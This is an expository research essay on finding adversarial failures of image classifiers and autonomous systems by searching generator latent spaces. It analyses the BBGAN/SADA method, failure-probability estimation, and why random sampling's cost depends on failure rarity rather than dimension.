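# Finding adversarial regions in semantic latent spaces: sampling, gradients and bounds

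## Latent spaces, semantic changes and adversarial regions

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a confidence for each class on a fixed list, such as teapot, truck or stingray. Classifiers with high average accuracy can still fail on particular pictures, and anyone who plans to use one in a car or a hospital has reason to look for those pictures beforehand. A tester can search by making small changes to the pixels of an existing photograph, or by varying the inputs of a second program that makes the pictures. These inputs might be the angle of a virtual camera, the position of a lamp, or the random numbers from which a generative model produces an image. Each setting of the inputs yields a complete picture, and the tester looks for settings whose pictures the classifier gets wrong. A tester can try nearly every setting of one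 or two inputs but not of hundreds, and researchers disagree about which methods still work with that many.

### From a vector to a picture

A generator G is any function that turns a list of numbers into an image. The most familiar kind is a renderer. In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) gave a renderer a 3D model of an object, along with the camera's azimuth (its angle around the object) and elevation (its angle above the horizontal). Named quantities like these are called semantic parameters, written u.

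Other generators learn from example images. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on digits and faces. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns a vector z of random numbers, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs a number meant to separate real images from generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate them better and the generator to make the separation harder, until the generated images look real. The generator can then be used on its own. The vector z is called the latent vector, the space of all such vectors is the latent space, and the distribution they are drawn from is the prior. Unlike camera angles, the coordinates of z usually have no names, and one coordinate may affect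 pose, colour and background at once. Song and colleagues used a class-conditional GAN, which also takes a label, so every z combined with the label "7" should give a picture of a 7.

Newer generators offer more latent spaces to search. In StyleGAN, one network maps z to an intermediate vector, which is then turned into a set of style vectors that each control synthesis at one resolution (*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, 2026). A diffusion model starts from Gaussian noise, removes predicted noise step by step, and decodes the result into pixels. If the text prompt is fixed and the sampling steps are deterministic, the starting noise alone determines the image, so it can serve as a latent vector too. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) varied only this noise and, for every one of 1,000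 prompts, found images that got past a detector of AI-generated pictures.

One can also start from a real picture. An encoder compresses it into a latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into pixels. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, encode a test picture, shift its code towards that of a picture from another class, and decode the result. They prefer this to mutating pixels because the decoded pictures tend to stay plausible and close in meaning to the original.

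### The score and access to it

Now connect the generator to the classifier under test and record one number, the classifier's confidence in the correct class y. This is the score:

f(z) = C_y(G(z)), with 0 ≤ f(z) ≤ 1.

Here C_y is the classifier's output for class y. For scene parameters, u replaces z. A query is one evaluation of f, which requires generating one picture and running the classifier on it once. Hamdi and Ghanem plotted f for a teapot viewed from every azimuth, a one-dimensional search space, and found that a small change in azimuth reduced the score of the classifier InceptionV3 from 100% to almost zero.

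White-box access means that the tester can compute the gradient of f, the list of n slopes that shows in which direction the score falls fastest. Black-box access means that the tester can only choose inputs and see outputs. The gradient has to pass through the generator as well as the classifier, so having the classifier's weights may not be enough. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020) tests object detectors, driving agents and racing drones in simulators, which it treats as functions that one can query but not differentiate. The amount of information in the outputs also varies between black-box settings. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) assumes that the tester sees the classifier's output probabilities, which are much more informative than a label alone.

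The number of coordinates, n, varies enormously from one kind of search to another.

| Searched space | n | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera azimuth and elevation | 2 | Hamdi and Ghanem |
| Camera height, camera pitch, weather | 3 | Hamdi and colleagues, driving |
| Camera, light and object settings | 8 | Hamdi and colleagues, object detection |
| Anchor points of a race track | 6 to 10 | Hamdi and colleagues, drones |
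| Latent vector z of a GAN | hundreds | 512 in StyleGAN |
| Style vectors | thousands | StyleGAN, all layers together |
| Starting noise of a diffusion model | 16,384 | Stable Diffusion, a 4×64×64 array |

Even the last of these is small compared with the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers.

### Semantic changes and pixel perturbations

The classic adversarial example is a pixel perturbation. The attacker takes a correctly classified image x and looks for an image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε that the classifier gets wrong. Because ε is tiny, the attacker can assume that x′ still shows the same thing as x.

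A semantic adversarial example can differ visibly from the original. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, altered photographs of faces through a generative model with adjustable attributes such as eyeglasses, age and skin complexion, and looked for settings that changed a gender classifier's output. Such a change is large in pixel terms, but a person would give the same answer before and after it. Hamdi and colleagues argue that changes of viewpoint or lighting deserve attention because they are more likely to occur in practice than carefully computed pixel noise. This argument is plausible for camera angles, but it applies less obviously to an arbitrary point in a 512-dimensional latent space, which corresponds to no event that anyone could describe beforehand.

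Without a small ε, what the picture shows has to be established some other way. Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic-looking image on which the classifier and human judgement disagree. For each digit, they generated 1,000 images that a classifier got wrong despite its mathematical guarantee against small pixel perturbations, and showed each image to five crowd workers. The majority confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of cases overall but in only 57.3% for the digit 1. The remaining images were failures of the generator, or at least too odd to count as classifier errors. These results do not contradict the guarantee, which covers only small perturbations. *SCOOTER* (2025) finds that the term "unrestricted adversarial example" is used loosely and proposes a definition under which the label most people would choose must stay the same. Duan and colleagues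 count any change in the classifier's prediction relative to the original picture, and concede that such a change is not always an error. Failure counts from these papers therefore measure slightly different things.

### Two uses of a GAN

GANs play two roles in this literature that are easy to confuse. Song and colleagues use an image GAN to provide the latent space for their attack. The GAN's weights stay fixed while a separate optimiser searches that space for a z whose generated image the classifier mislabels.

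SADA uses a GAN, called BBGAN, as the attacker. BBGAN outputs a short list of scene parameters, for example eight numbers for camera, light and object, and a simulator turns that list into a picture. It learns from parameter settings at which the tested system scored badly, rather than from photographs, so its outputs come to concentrate on failures. BBGAN also takes a random input vector, but SADA doesn't search this vector and uses it only to supply variety. "Dimension" therefore means the length of the input z in Song and colleagues' work and the length of the output list in SADA.

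### Adversarial sets and adversarial regions

The adversarial set A contains every point of the searched space at which the tested model fails. If failure means a score at or below some threshold τ, then

A = {z : f(z) ≤ τ}.

Gibson and colleagues use the same definition with the sign reversed, so their score rises as the model does worse and their set contains everything at or above a threshold. The size of the set depends on the threshold chosen. Hamdi and colleagues counted an object detector as fooled when its confidence was 0.3 or less, and a lower limit would have given a smaller set. Failure can also be defined without τ, as any case where another class scores higher than y.

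The phrase "adversarial region" has at least three meanings. In the geometric sense, it is a connected part of A, where any failure can be reached from any other without passing through a correctly classified picture. A may have many such parts, and some may be hard to predict from the points around them. Hamdi and Ghanem's plots show patches of failure, which they call semantic traps, surrounded by views that the classifier recognises with confidence.

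Their own formal definition instead describes an adversarial region as a box, a ≤ u ≤ b in every coordinate, that contains a chosen starting point and over which the average score is at most a small number ε_m. If the mean score in a box is 0.1, as much as a fifth of the box may still score 0.5 or higher. The printed definition also requires the variance of the score to be at least some small threshold. This conflicts with their remark that an adversarial box for f is a robust box for 1 − f, because robust boxes must have a variance below that threshold, and f and 1 − f always have the same variance.

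In the third and strictest sense, an adversarial region is a box in which the model provably fails at every point. The proof uses mathematical bounds on the network's outputs over the whole box. Such a region lies entirely inside A, whereas a box with a low average may include points outside A.

### Four tasks

A tester may want to know whether the model fails at all, in which case finding one failure is enough. Or the tester may want the failure nearest to a given picture or to the centre of the prior. Someone deciding whether to release a product will probably care more about the failure probability p, the chance that a random draw from the prior lands in A. Someone who wants to repair the model would like a map of all its failures.

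Engineers who validate aircraft and robots have established names for most of this. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes falsification (finding a failure), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. With a standard Gaussian prior, the most likely failure is also the one nearest to the origin, because the density depends only on distance from the origin and decreases with it. With a uniform prior, all points are equally likely, so the nearest failure is no more likely than any other.

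Solving one task does not necessarily solve the others. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure probability by modelling where failures lie also finds a failure and the most likely failure. But finding a failure does not give the failure probability, since falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Knowing p does not provide a map of the failures either. A hundred failures among independent random draws determine p to within about 10%, but a hundred points in 512 dimensions reveal little about the shape of A.

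Published studies often compare methods built for different tasks. Gibson and colleagues built ATLAS to recover as much of the adversarial set as possible, but they compare it with methods that include BayesOpt, an attack that stops at its first success. On a standard digit classifier, BayesOpt needed 36 queries on average to reach that success and ATLAS needed 164. With a budget of 650 queries, ATLAS found about 174 failures per experiment, while BayesOpt's count is 1 by construction. The two measures therefore rank the methods in opposite orders. Gibson and colleagues note that BayesOpt stops at one success, and they evaluate it only on success rate and speed.

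### A claim about dimension

Hamdi and Ghanem say that their 2019 method, which grows a box around a single starting point, scales better with the dimension n than SADA, a sampling method they also co-authored. They write that existing semantic attacks either handle individual examples, as in Alcorn and colleagues' work on strange poses of familiar objects, or look for whole distributions of failures but "rely on sampling methods, which do not scale with dimensionality".

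Neither paper tests this in a large space. Hamdi and Ghanem's experiments have two parameters, and SADA's have between three and ten. Hamdi and Ghanem calculate that mapping eight parameters completely, on a grid with 180 values per parameter, would require 180⁸, or about 1.1×10¹⁸, pictures. SADA instead drew 20,000 random settings per object class for its eight parameters. The two methods also perform different tasks, since SADA learns to produce failures from anywhere in the space and Hamdi and Ghanem's method describes the region around a given point.

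### A toy problem

A small artificial example makes it possible to compare costs. Take a latent space of 512 dimensions with a standard Gaussian prior, so that each coordinate of z is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. Fix a vector w of length 1, unknown to the tester, and let the model fail exactly where

w·z ≥ 5.

For methods that use a score as well as a verdict, suppose that the score f falls steadily as w·z grows. The adversarial set is then everything beyond the flat boundary w·z = 5. This set is connected, and the direction w and the number 5 describe it completely.

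Because w has length 1, the product w·z is itself a standard Gaussian number, and the failure probability is the chance that such a number reaches 5:

p = 1 − Φ(5) ≈ 2.9×10⁻⁷,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Independent draws from the prior therefore hit one failure in about 3.5 million. Real adversarial sets can be curved and broken into pieces, and they can be far more common than this. In the test functions on which Gibson and colleagues tried out ATLAS, failures fill 5% of the space, so that one random draw in twenty finds one.

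## Learning a distribution of failures with a GAN

Hamdi and Ghanem were referring to the SADA method when they wrote that sampling does not scale with dimension. Most attacks return one failure at a time. Hamdi and colleagues wanted a program that could produce new failures on demand, so that a tester could look at a few hundred and see what they have in common. Their attacker, BBGAN, learns to do this from examples of failures. There are none at the start, so the method first searches for some at random.

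The system under test runs in a simulated scene with n adjustable parameters and receives a score. A setting of these parameters counts as a failure if the score is at or below a threshold: 0.3 for an object detector's confidence in the correct class, 0.6 for a driving agent's average success over five trips, and 0.7 for the share of gates a racing drone passes. Hamdi and colleagues want to learn the "fooling distribution", a distribution that can produce every failing setting and no others. This definition determines which settings may occur but not how often each should.

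### How BBGAN learns

Training has four steps:

1. Draw N settings uniformly from the allowed ranges.
2. Run the tested system at each setting and record the score. This costs N queries.
3. Sort the settings by score and keep the s lowest that count as failures. Hamdi and colleagues call these the induced set, S.
4. Train a small GAN on S, as if the settings in it were real samples from the fooling distribution.

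The generator and the discriminator have two layers each. Since G already stands for the program that makes the pictures, call BBGAN's generator H, so that H(z) is the list of settings it produces from a random vector z. The discriminator D outputs a number between 0 and 1, high if a list seems to come from the induced set. Training uses the loss

min_H max_D E_{u∼S}[log D(u)] + E_z[log(1 − D(H(z)))].

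The first term is large when D gives high values to settings from the induced set, and the second is large when D gives low values to generated ones. Training D raises the sum, and training H lowers it. The tested system's score is used only in step 3, to choose which settings enter S, and not in this loss, so the method needs no gradients from the simulator or the tested system.

Hamdi and colleagues derive this loss from a harder problem. They first seek a generator with the lowest expected score whose outputs are exactly the set of failures, then relax the condition to require only that every output be a failure. A generator that always returned the single worst setting would solve the relaxed problem. The GAN loss discourages this because H does best when it matches the whole induced set, but it cannot recover failures missing from that set.

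### Boosting

Step 2 takes almost all the time. One driving episode takes 15 minutes, so 1,000 of them take 250 hours of simulation. Training the GAN is quick by comparison. The example command in Hamdi and colleagues' published code runs 600 training steps on an induced set of 50.

They therefore add a procedure called boosting, which reuses what the first GAN has learned. Write Ω_k for the pool of scored settings at stage k, starting with the N random draws. The next pool is

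Ω_{k+1} = Ω_k ∪ {βN settings generated by H_k},

where β is the boosting rate. The program scores the generated settings, sorts the enlarged pool, selects a new induced set from it and trains a new GAN. If the first GAN's samples score lower than the random draws, they push the random draws out of the induced set, and the next GAN concentrates on them. Hamdi and colleagues set β to 0.5, because with low values the induced set hardly changed. Scoring half as many settings again was too expensive, so they scored only a tenth as many and entered each one five times. An induced set of 100 made up entirely of such repeated entries would contain only 20 different settings.

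### The experiments

Hamdi and colleagues tested YOLOv3, a fast object detector that was current at the time, on 12 classes of object. They used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to render each object in a city scene. The code's documentation lists eight parameters: the camera's distance, azimuth and pitch, the light's azimuth and pitch, and the red, green and blue values of the object's colour. They drew N = 20,000 settings of these parameters per class, 240,000 in all, and kept the s = 100 worst from each.

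For driving, they used the CARLA simulator and three parameters, and for drones they varied the shape of the race track. The track is a smooth curve defined by three, four or five anchor points with two coordinates each, so n is 6, 8 or 10. N was only 1,000 in both applications because of the computation required.

Several other methods served as comparisons. Some fitted one Gaussian, or a mixture of Gaussians, to the same induced set. A support vector machine and Gaussian-process regression used all N scored settings to predict the scores of new ones. The detection tests also included Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each query and ran for 10,000 steps. Hamdi and colleagues left it out of the driving and drone tests because its queries have to run one after another.

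Each method then produced new settings, 250 per class in detection and 100 per task elsewhere. The fooling rate is the percentage of these settings at which the tested system failed. In detection, the average fooling rate was 45.7% for random settings, 56.1% for Bayesian optimisation, 74.5% for BBGAN and 80.5% for boosted BBGAN. The next table lists the results for all tasks, along with the number of dimensions and the share of the original N uniform draws that failed.

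| Task | n | Failures among the N draws | Best other method | BBGAN | Boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, straight | 3 | 10.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Driving, one curve | 3 | 19.5% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Driving, navigation | 3 | 46.3% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Drone, 3 anchors | 6 | 17.0% | 74% | 42% | 86% |
| Drone, 4 anchors | 8 | 23.5% | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| Object detection, average | 8 | 37.1% | 56.1% | 74.5% | 80.5% |
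| Drone, 5 anchors | 10 | 15.8% | 44% | 86% | 92% |

Hamdi and colleagues note that BBGAN's lead is largest on the tasks with more dimensions, and the table broadly supports this. The simpler methods are just as good with three parameters, but with ten, BBGAN reaches 86% and the best alternative reaches 44%. This is some evidence against the claim that the method breaks down as n grows, at least for n between 3 and 10.

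The trend is uneven, however. On the three-anchor tracks, plain BBGAN did worse than a single Gaussian, which reached 49.3%. For the four-anchor tracks, the main table lists 94% and 98%, but a second table in the supplementary material lists 52% and 58%. With the lower figures, BBGAN would trail Gaussian-process regression by a wide margin. In the detection results, the original 20,000 draws per class and the "random" comparison are both uniform, so they should fail equally often, yet their failure rates are 37.1% and 45.7%. With 3,000 random settings, chance would explain a gap of one or two percentage points. The discrepancy is too small to overturn BBGAN's lead over random settings, but it makes the exact size of that lead uncertain.

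### Fooling rate and coverage

A high fooling rate does not show that BBGAN has learned the distribution of failures. A program that found one reliable failure and repeated it 250 times would score close to 100%. GANs are prone to a similar problem called mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a small part of the variety in its training data. Hamdi and colleagues looked for mode collapse by inspecting the generated images and the distribution of each parameter, and by checking that the standard deviation of the samples was not zero.

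The reported standard deviations are nevertheless low. In detection every parameter runs from −1 to 1, and uniform draws have a standard deviation of 0.577. The average standard deviation is 0.119 for BBGAN's samples and 0.100 for the boosted version's. If each parameter varied evenly over an interval with a standard deviation of 0.119, the box would fill about three millionths of the eight-dimensional space. Failures fill more than a third of it. The average may hide wide variation in one or two parameters, but the samples cover a small part of the adversarial set.

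This narrowness doesn't come from the training data. A Gaussian fitted to a set of points has the same spread as the points, and the one Hamdi and colleagues fitted to the induced set had a spread of 0.548, almost that of uniform draws. BBGAN, trained on the same points, generated settings from only a small part of the region they covered. In twelve examples, the generated settings were between 0.43 and 0.87 from the nearest training setting, so BBGAN wasn't simply copying the training data. It seems to have concentrated on a patch where failures are dense, which would explain both its high fooling rate and its low spread.

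Boosting makes the samples even less varied. On the five-anchor tracks, it raised the fooling rate from 86% to 92% but reduced the spread from 0.202 to 0.003, so the boosted generator produced practically the same track every time. This is enough to find one reliable failure, but not to map all the ways a drone can crash.

A narrow set of samples can also stop working all at once when conditions change. In a smaller experiment with four angles, Hamdi and colleagues trained BBGAN on a simplified model of a car, and 96.4% of its samples fooled the detector. On a detailed model of a car, the same samples fooled it 0.0% of the time, although random angles did so 26.0% of the time. Samples learned on the detailed car transferred much better, fooling the detector 90.4% of the time on the simple one. What BBGAN learned also carried over partly to real photographs. When the researchers photographed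 a toy motorbike from the learned angles, 21% of the pictures fooled the detector, compared with 4.3% from random angles.

The learned samples helped with diagnosis. For most objects, views from above and behind or from above and in front tended to fool the detector. The driving agent handled changes in weather but not slight changes in its camera's height or pitch. Drones failed on tracks with very sharp turns. Testers can act on such findings without knowing every way a system fails.

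Mode collapse remains a problem in newer work on driving. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two learned failure-search methods to commercial planning software and lists preventing mode collapse as future work.

### The convergence argument

Hamdi and colleagues argue that BBGAN learns the full fooling distribution if it has enough samples. They take the score, subtract the failure threshold and replace anything negative with zero:

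g(u) = max(0, Q(u) − ε),

where Q(u) is the score at setting u and ε is the threshold. Every failure then has g = 0, the lowest possible value, so finding all failures is the same as finding all the minima of g. A theorem about exhaustive search says that sampling a bounded space ever more densely will eventually come as close as one likes to the minimum of a function. From this they infer that the induced set approaches the full set of failures as N goes to infinity. A standard result on GANs then implies that a generator trained on that set will reproduce its distribution.

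Exhaustive search eventually succeeds in any number of dimensions, but the theorem gives no bound on how long it takes. Hamdi and colleagues say that the number of samples needed for a representative induced set depends on the dimension of the parameters, but they give no formula. The argument therefore supports the method in principle without showing how much sampling it needs in a large space.

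The argument also treats all failures equally, because g is zero for each of them, whereas the program sorts the draws by raw score and keeps the 100 lowest. About 7,400 of the 20,000 draws in an average detection class were failures, so the induced set contained roughly the worst 1.3% of them. If N grows while s stays at 100, the induced set moves towards the lowest scores and becomes less representative of all failures. To approach the full distribution of failures, s would have to grow along with N.

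### Counting the failures

Whether a finite budget is enough depends on the expected number of failures among the random draws, N·p, and the induced set never ran short in any of the tasks. In detection, the expected number was 20,000 × 0.371, or about 7,400 per class. Even for aeroplanes, where failures were rarest, 8.64% of the draws failed, or about 1,700. The driving and drone tasks had fewer draws, but each still had between about 100 and 460 failures.

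If p = 10⁻⁵, the expected number of failures among 20,000 draws is 0.2, and about four runs in five will find none. In those runs the induced set is empty and the GAN has nothing to learn from. Filling a set of 100 would take about 10 million queries. At 15 minutes per driving episode, that is 2.5 million hours, or 285 years on one machine. In general, N draws can be expected to yield s failures only if p is at least about s/N, which is 0.5% for the detection experiment. Even the aeroplanes, at 8.64%, were far above that. But with only 1,000 draws, filling a set of 100 requires p to be about 10%, and the straight driving task, at 10.6%, barely met this.

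Boosting does not remove the need for initial failures. In Hamdi and colleagues' procedure, each induced set contains only settings that meet the failure threshold, so the first GAN must be trained on failures before it can generate any for the second. A tester could drop this condition and train on the lowest-scoring settings even if they are not failures. That might work where the score falls gradually toward a failure, but it would turn the procedure into a form of steered sampling, and SADA's experiments do not test it on rare failures.

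Even where failures were plentiful, BBGAN did worse in the classes with fewer of them. Its fooling rate was between 13.2% and 54.4% in the four detection classes with the lowest failure shares (aeroplane, bicycle, bottle and motorbike), and at least 81.6% in the other eight. All twelve classes had eight parameters, so dimension cannot explain the difference. Noise in the scores may be part of the reason. For each rendering, the program picks one of the class's roughly eight 3D models at random, so the same setting can fail on one query and pass on the next. Sorting by score favours settings that happened to be rendered with a difficult model, and where failures are rare, many of those settings will pass with a different one.

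Later studies treat the rarity of failures as a separate problem. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists it as one of three obstacles, alongside high dimension and multiple kinds of failure. It replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns the sequences of sensor errors that lead to collisions, and reports that this takes far fewer samples than plain random simulation. In *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that a generative model trained on only a few recorded failures may fit the noise in the data, or stay so close to its prior assumptions that it learns hardly anything from the failures. They use a regularised normalizing flow, a generative model built from reversible steps, which makes better use of a few failures but still needs at least one.

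The expected number of failures among the random draws is N·p, so the dimension n affects this first stage only if p shrinks as n grows. Failures that fill a third of the space are as easy to find in 512 dimensions as in three, and failures with p = 10⁻⁵ are equally hard to find in both. A higher dimension may also make the second stage harder, because the shape of a region can vary in more directions and a hundred points constrain it less.

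In the toy problem, nearly all of the effort goes into finding enough failures by random sampling, and learning their distribution is easy by comparison. With p ≈ 2.9×10⁻⁷, a budget of 20,000 draws yields 0.006 failures on average, and collecting a hundred would take about 350 million queries. Each of those hundred failures would have w·z slightly above 5 (5.19 on average), while its components in the other 511 directions would be random and mostly cancel out in the average. A Gaussian of unit variance centred on the average of the hundred points would therefore produce failures in about 57% of its draws, with no GAN needed. The 512 dimensions hardly hinder the learning in this example, though a curved or broken adversarial set would be harder to learn.

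## What dimension does to blind sampling

Hamdi and Ghanem don't explain why sampling should scale badly with dimension. The argument is presumably that finding a failure takes many random draws when failures are rare, that failures become rarer as the space gains dimensions, and that learning where the failures lie takes samples from every part of the adversarial set. The first claim is true, but the number of draws depends only on how rare the failures are. The other two claims hold only in some spaces.

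### The cost of one failure

Let m be the expected number of draws up to and including the first failure. The first draw always costs one query. With probability 1 − p it misses, and the tester is back at the start with another m draws to expect. Therefore

m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p.

If each draw has probability p of being a failure, N draws contain at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is only about 63% when N = 1/p. A tester needs about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of finding a failure. A tester who sees no failure in N draws can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N, or 0.015% after 20,000 draws.

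Measuring p takes longer. Count each draw as 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. This number has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the average of N independent draws has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing the standard deviation by p gives the relative error,

√((1 − p)/(Np)),

which Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, give as the error of plain random simulation. Setting it to 0.1 and solving for N yields 100(1 − p)/p, or about 100/p when p is small. In *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) put the same rule in powers of ten: a failure probability of about 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² draws. The 10% is one standard deviation, so roughly one estimate in three will be further off than that.

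Neither 1/p nor 100/p contains n, the number of coordinates, because the derivations assume only that the draws are independent and that each fails with the same probability p. They don't use the shape of the adversarial set either. A larger n makes each query slightly slower, but drawing 512 random numbers instead of two adds almost no time compared with generating and classifying a picture.

In the toy problem, where one draw in 3.5 million fails, estimating p to within 10% takes about 350 million draws. A tester who can generate and classify a hundred pictures a second would wait about ten hours for the first failure and 40 days for the estimate.

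### Grids and random draws

Hamdi and Ghanem give only one figure for how many pictures sampling would require, which is 180⁸ for a complete grid over eight parameters. Their comparison of methods includes grid sampling, which needs Nⁿ points for N values on each of n axes, but not random sampling.

Such a grid maps the whole space at its resolution, since it hits every box that is at least one grid step wide on each axis. That is a much harder task than finding out whether the model fails. Any method that has to visit every cell needs at least as many points as the grid, and random sampling would need about 42 times as many to land at least once in each of the 180⁸ cells.

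Random sampling can work well in eight dimensions when failures are common. In Hamdi and colleagues' object-detection experiment, which had eight parameters, 37.1% of the random draws were failures. At that rate, a tester finds a failure after about three draws on average, and about 170 draws estimate the failure probability with a relative standard error of 10%. A grid would need 256 points to have just two values on each axis.

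Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared grids and random draws in a simulation. They were studying hyper-parameters, the settings chosen before training a neural network, but the search problem is similar. They hid a box that filled 1% of a unit cube and measured how often different sets of points hit it. The chance that at least one of T random draws hits the box is 1 − 0.99ᵀ, or about 63% for 100 draws and 95% for 300. The formula is the same in their three-dimensional and five-dimensional tests because the box filled 1% of the volume in both.

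Most grids did worse than random draws, although a few did best when the hidden box had equal sides. On long, thin boxes no grid was competitive. If such a box contains one grid point, it often contains several in a row, which wastes queries, while other boxes fit between the rows and contain no points. The Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points spread more evenly than random ones, beat random draws by a few percentage points. Bergstra and Bengio expect this small advantage to disappear when the number of dimensions is large relative to the number of queries.

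### When failures become rarer

The number of samples that blind sampling needs depends on p. As the dimension n grows, p may fall, stay the same or rise, depending on what makes the model fail.

Suppose the n parameters are uniform and independent, and the model fails only when every one of them lies in the bad half of its range. The adversarial set is then a box that covers half of each axis, and a random draw lands in it with probability p = 0.5ⁿ. With eight parameters, p is 0.4%, or about one failure in 256 draws. With 20 it is about one in a million, and with 100 it is 8×10⁻³¹, which is too rare to find by sampling in practice. The width of the box matters too. If it covered only a tenth of each axis, p would be 10⁻⁸ with eight parameters. Conversely, a box that holds 1% of a 512-dimensional cube has to cover 99.1% of every axis.

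Now suppose that each parameter has an extreme 1% of its range that causes a failure by itself. The model passes only if all n parameters avoid their extremes, so the failure probability is p = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which rises with n.

In the toy problem p doesn't change at all, since w·z is a standard Gaussian number whatever n is.

| n | Every parameter in its bad half | Any parameter in its extreme 1% | Toy problem |
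|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.0% | 2.9×10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 0.4% | 7.7% | 2.9×10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 9.5×10⁻⁷ | 18% | 2.9×10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 7.9×10⁻³¹ | 63% | 2.9×10⁻⁷ |
| 512 | 7×10⁻¹⁵⁵ | 99.4% | 2.9×10⁻⁷ |

Researchers who study rare failures deliberately use test problems whose failure probability doesn't change with dimension. Kruse and colleagues ran one called Branches in 40 and 60 dimensions. It has a standard Gaussian prior and counts a point as a failure if it lies beyond any of four flat boundaries, each 3.5 from the origin. The failure probability is about 0.09% in any even number of dimensions, so blind sampling finds a failure about once every 1,100 draws.

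Suppose a tester lets one more parameter vary, such as the position of a lamp that used to be fixed. The new failure probability p is the average of the failure probabilities at every lamp position, so p rises if the classifier did better than average at the old position and falls if it did worse. Default settings are usually chosen to give clear pictures, so I expect p to rise more often than fall in scenes like these, though nobody in this literature seems to have measured it.

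Hamdi and colleagues' drone experiments come closest to such a measurement. The failure rates on random tracks with 6, 8 and 10 parameters were 17.0%, 23.5% and 15.8%, so they did not fall steadily as dimension increased. Ten dimensions are few, however, and the result is weak evidence about a latent space with hundreds.

### Random steps from a starting point

High dimension hurts blind sampling far more when the tester starts from one particular picture. Suppose that picture lies at distance R/2 from a flat boundary, and the tester takes random steps of length R, each starting from the picture and going in a uniformly chosen direction. A step straight toward the boundary would go twice as far as it needs to.

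All the possible steps end on a sphere of radius R around the start. The boundary cuts a cap off this sphere, and a step succeeds if it ends on the cap. Because the boundary is half a radius away, the cap contains every direction within 60° of the shortest route, 60° being the angle whose cosine is ½. Cook (2023), in *Area and volume of hypersphere cap*, gives the area of such a cap in n dimensions in terms of the incomplete beta function. As a share of the whole sphere, it is

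½ · I_x((n − 1)/2, ½), with x = sin² 60° = ¾,

where I_x(a, b) is the integral of t^(a−1)(1 − t)^(b−1) from 0 to x, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1.

| n | Chance that a step crosses the boundary | Expected number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 4 |
| 8 | 8.5% | 12 |
| 20 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 50 | 9.4×10⁻⁵ | about 11,000 |
| 100 | 5.1×10⁻⁸ | about 20 million |
| 512 | 4×10⁻³⁴ | about 2×10³³ |

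Once n is large, every 16 extra dimensions make success about ten times less likely.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in n dimensions add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, 1/n, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. The choice of axes is arbitrary, so the same holds for the vector's component along the shortest route to the boundary. In 100 dimensions, a random step of length R typically moves about R/10 towards the boundary or away from it. A move of R/2 towards it is five standard deviations from the mean, or more than eleven in 512 dimensions.

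*N-sphere chord length distribution (2014)* proves that the distances between random points on a sphere follow the same cap formula. The chance in the table is therefore also the chance that two random points on a sphere lie less than one radius apart. This is true of a quarter of pairs in three dimensions and about one pair in 20 million in 100 dimensions.

The toy problem also has a flat boundary, but its failure probability is the same for every n because its samples get longer as n grows. A draw from a standard Gaussian has a typical length of about √n, which exactly offsets the 1/√n shrinkage in a random direction's typical component toward the boundary. In 512 dimensions, draws from the prior are about 22.6 long and cross the boundary at distance 5 once in 3.5 million attempts, while steps of length 10 from the origin would cross it with probability 4×10⁻³⁴. In three dimensions, the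 steps are more likely to cross, with a probability of 25% compared with 2.9×10⁻⁷ for the prior.

A tester could restore the odds by lengthening the steps in proportion to √n. But a long step in a latent space usually produces an entirely different picture, and the tester then learns nothing about the original.

### Learning the whole distribution

Hamdi and colleagues' method also has to learn the distribution of failures, so it matters which kinds of failure the random draws miss.

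If one kind of failure has probability q, then N draws miss it with probability (1 − q)^N, or about e^(−Nq). If a more common kind of failure supplies plenty of examples, the tester has no sign that this one is missing. The chance of missing it also depends on q and not directly on n.

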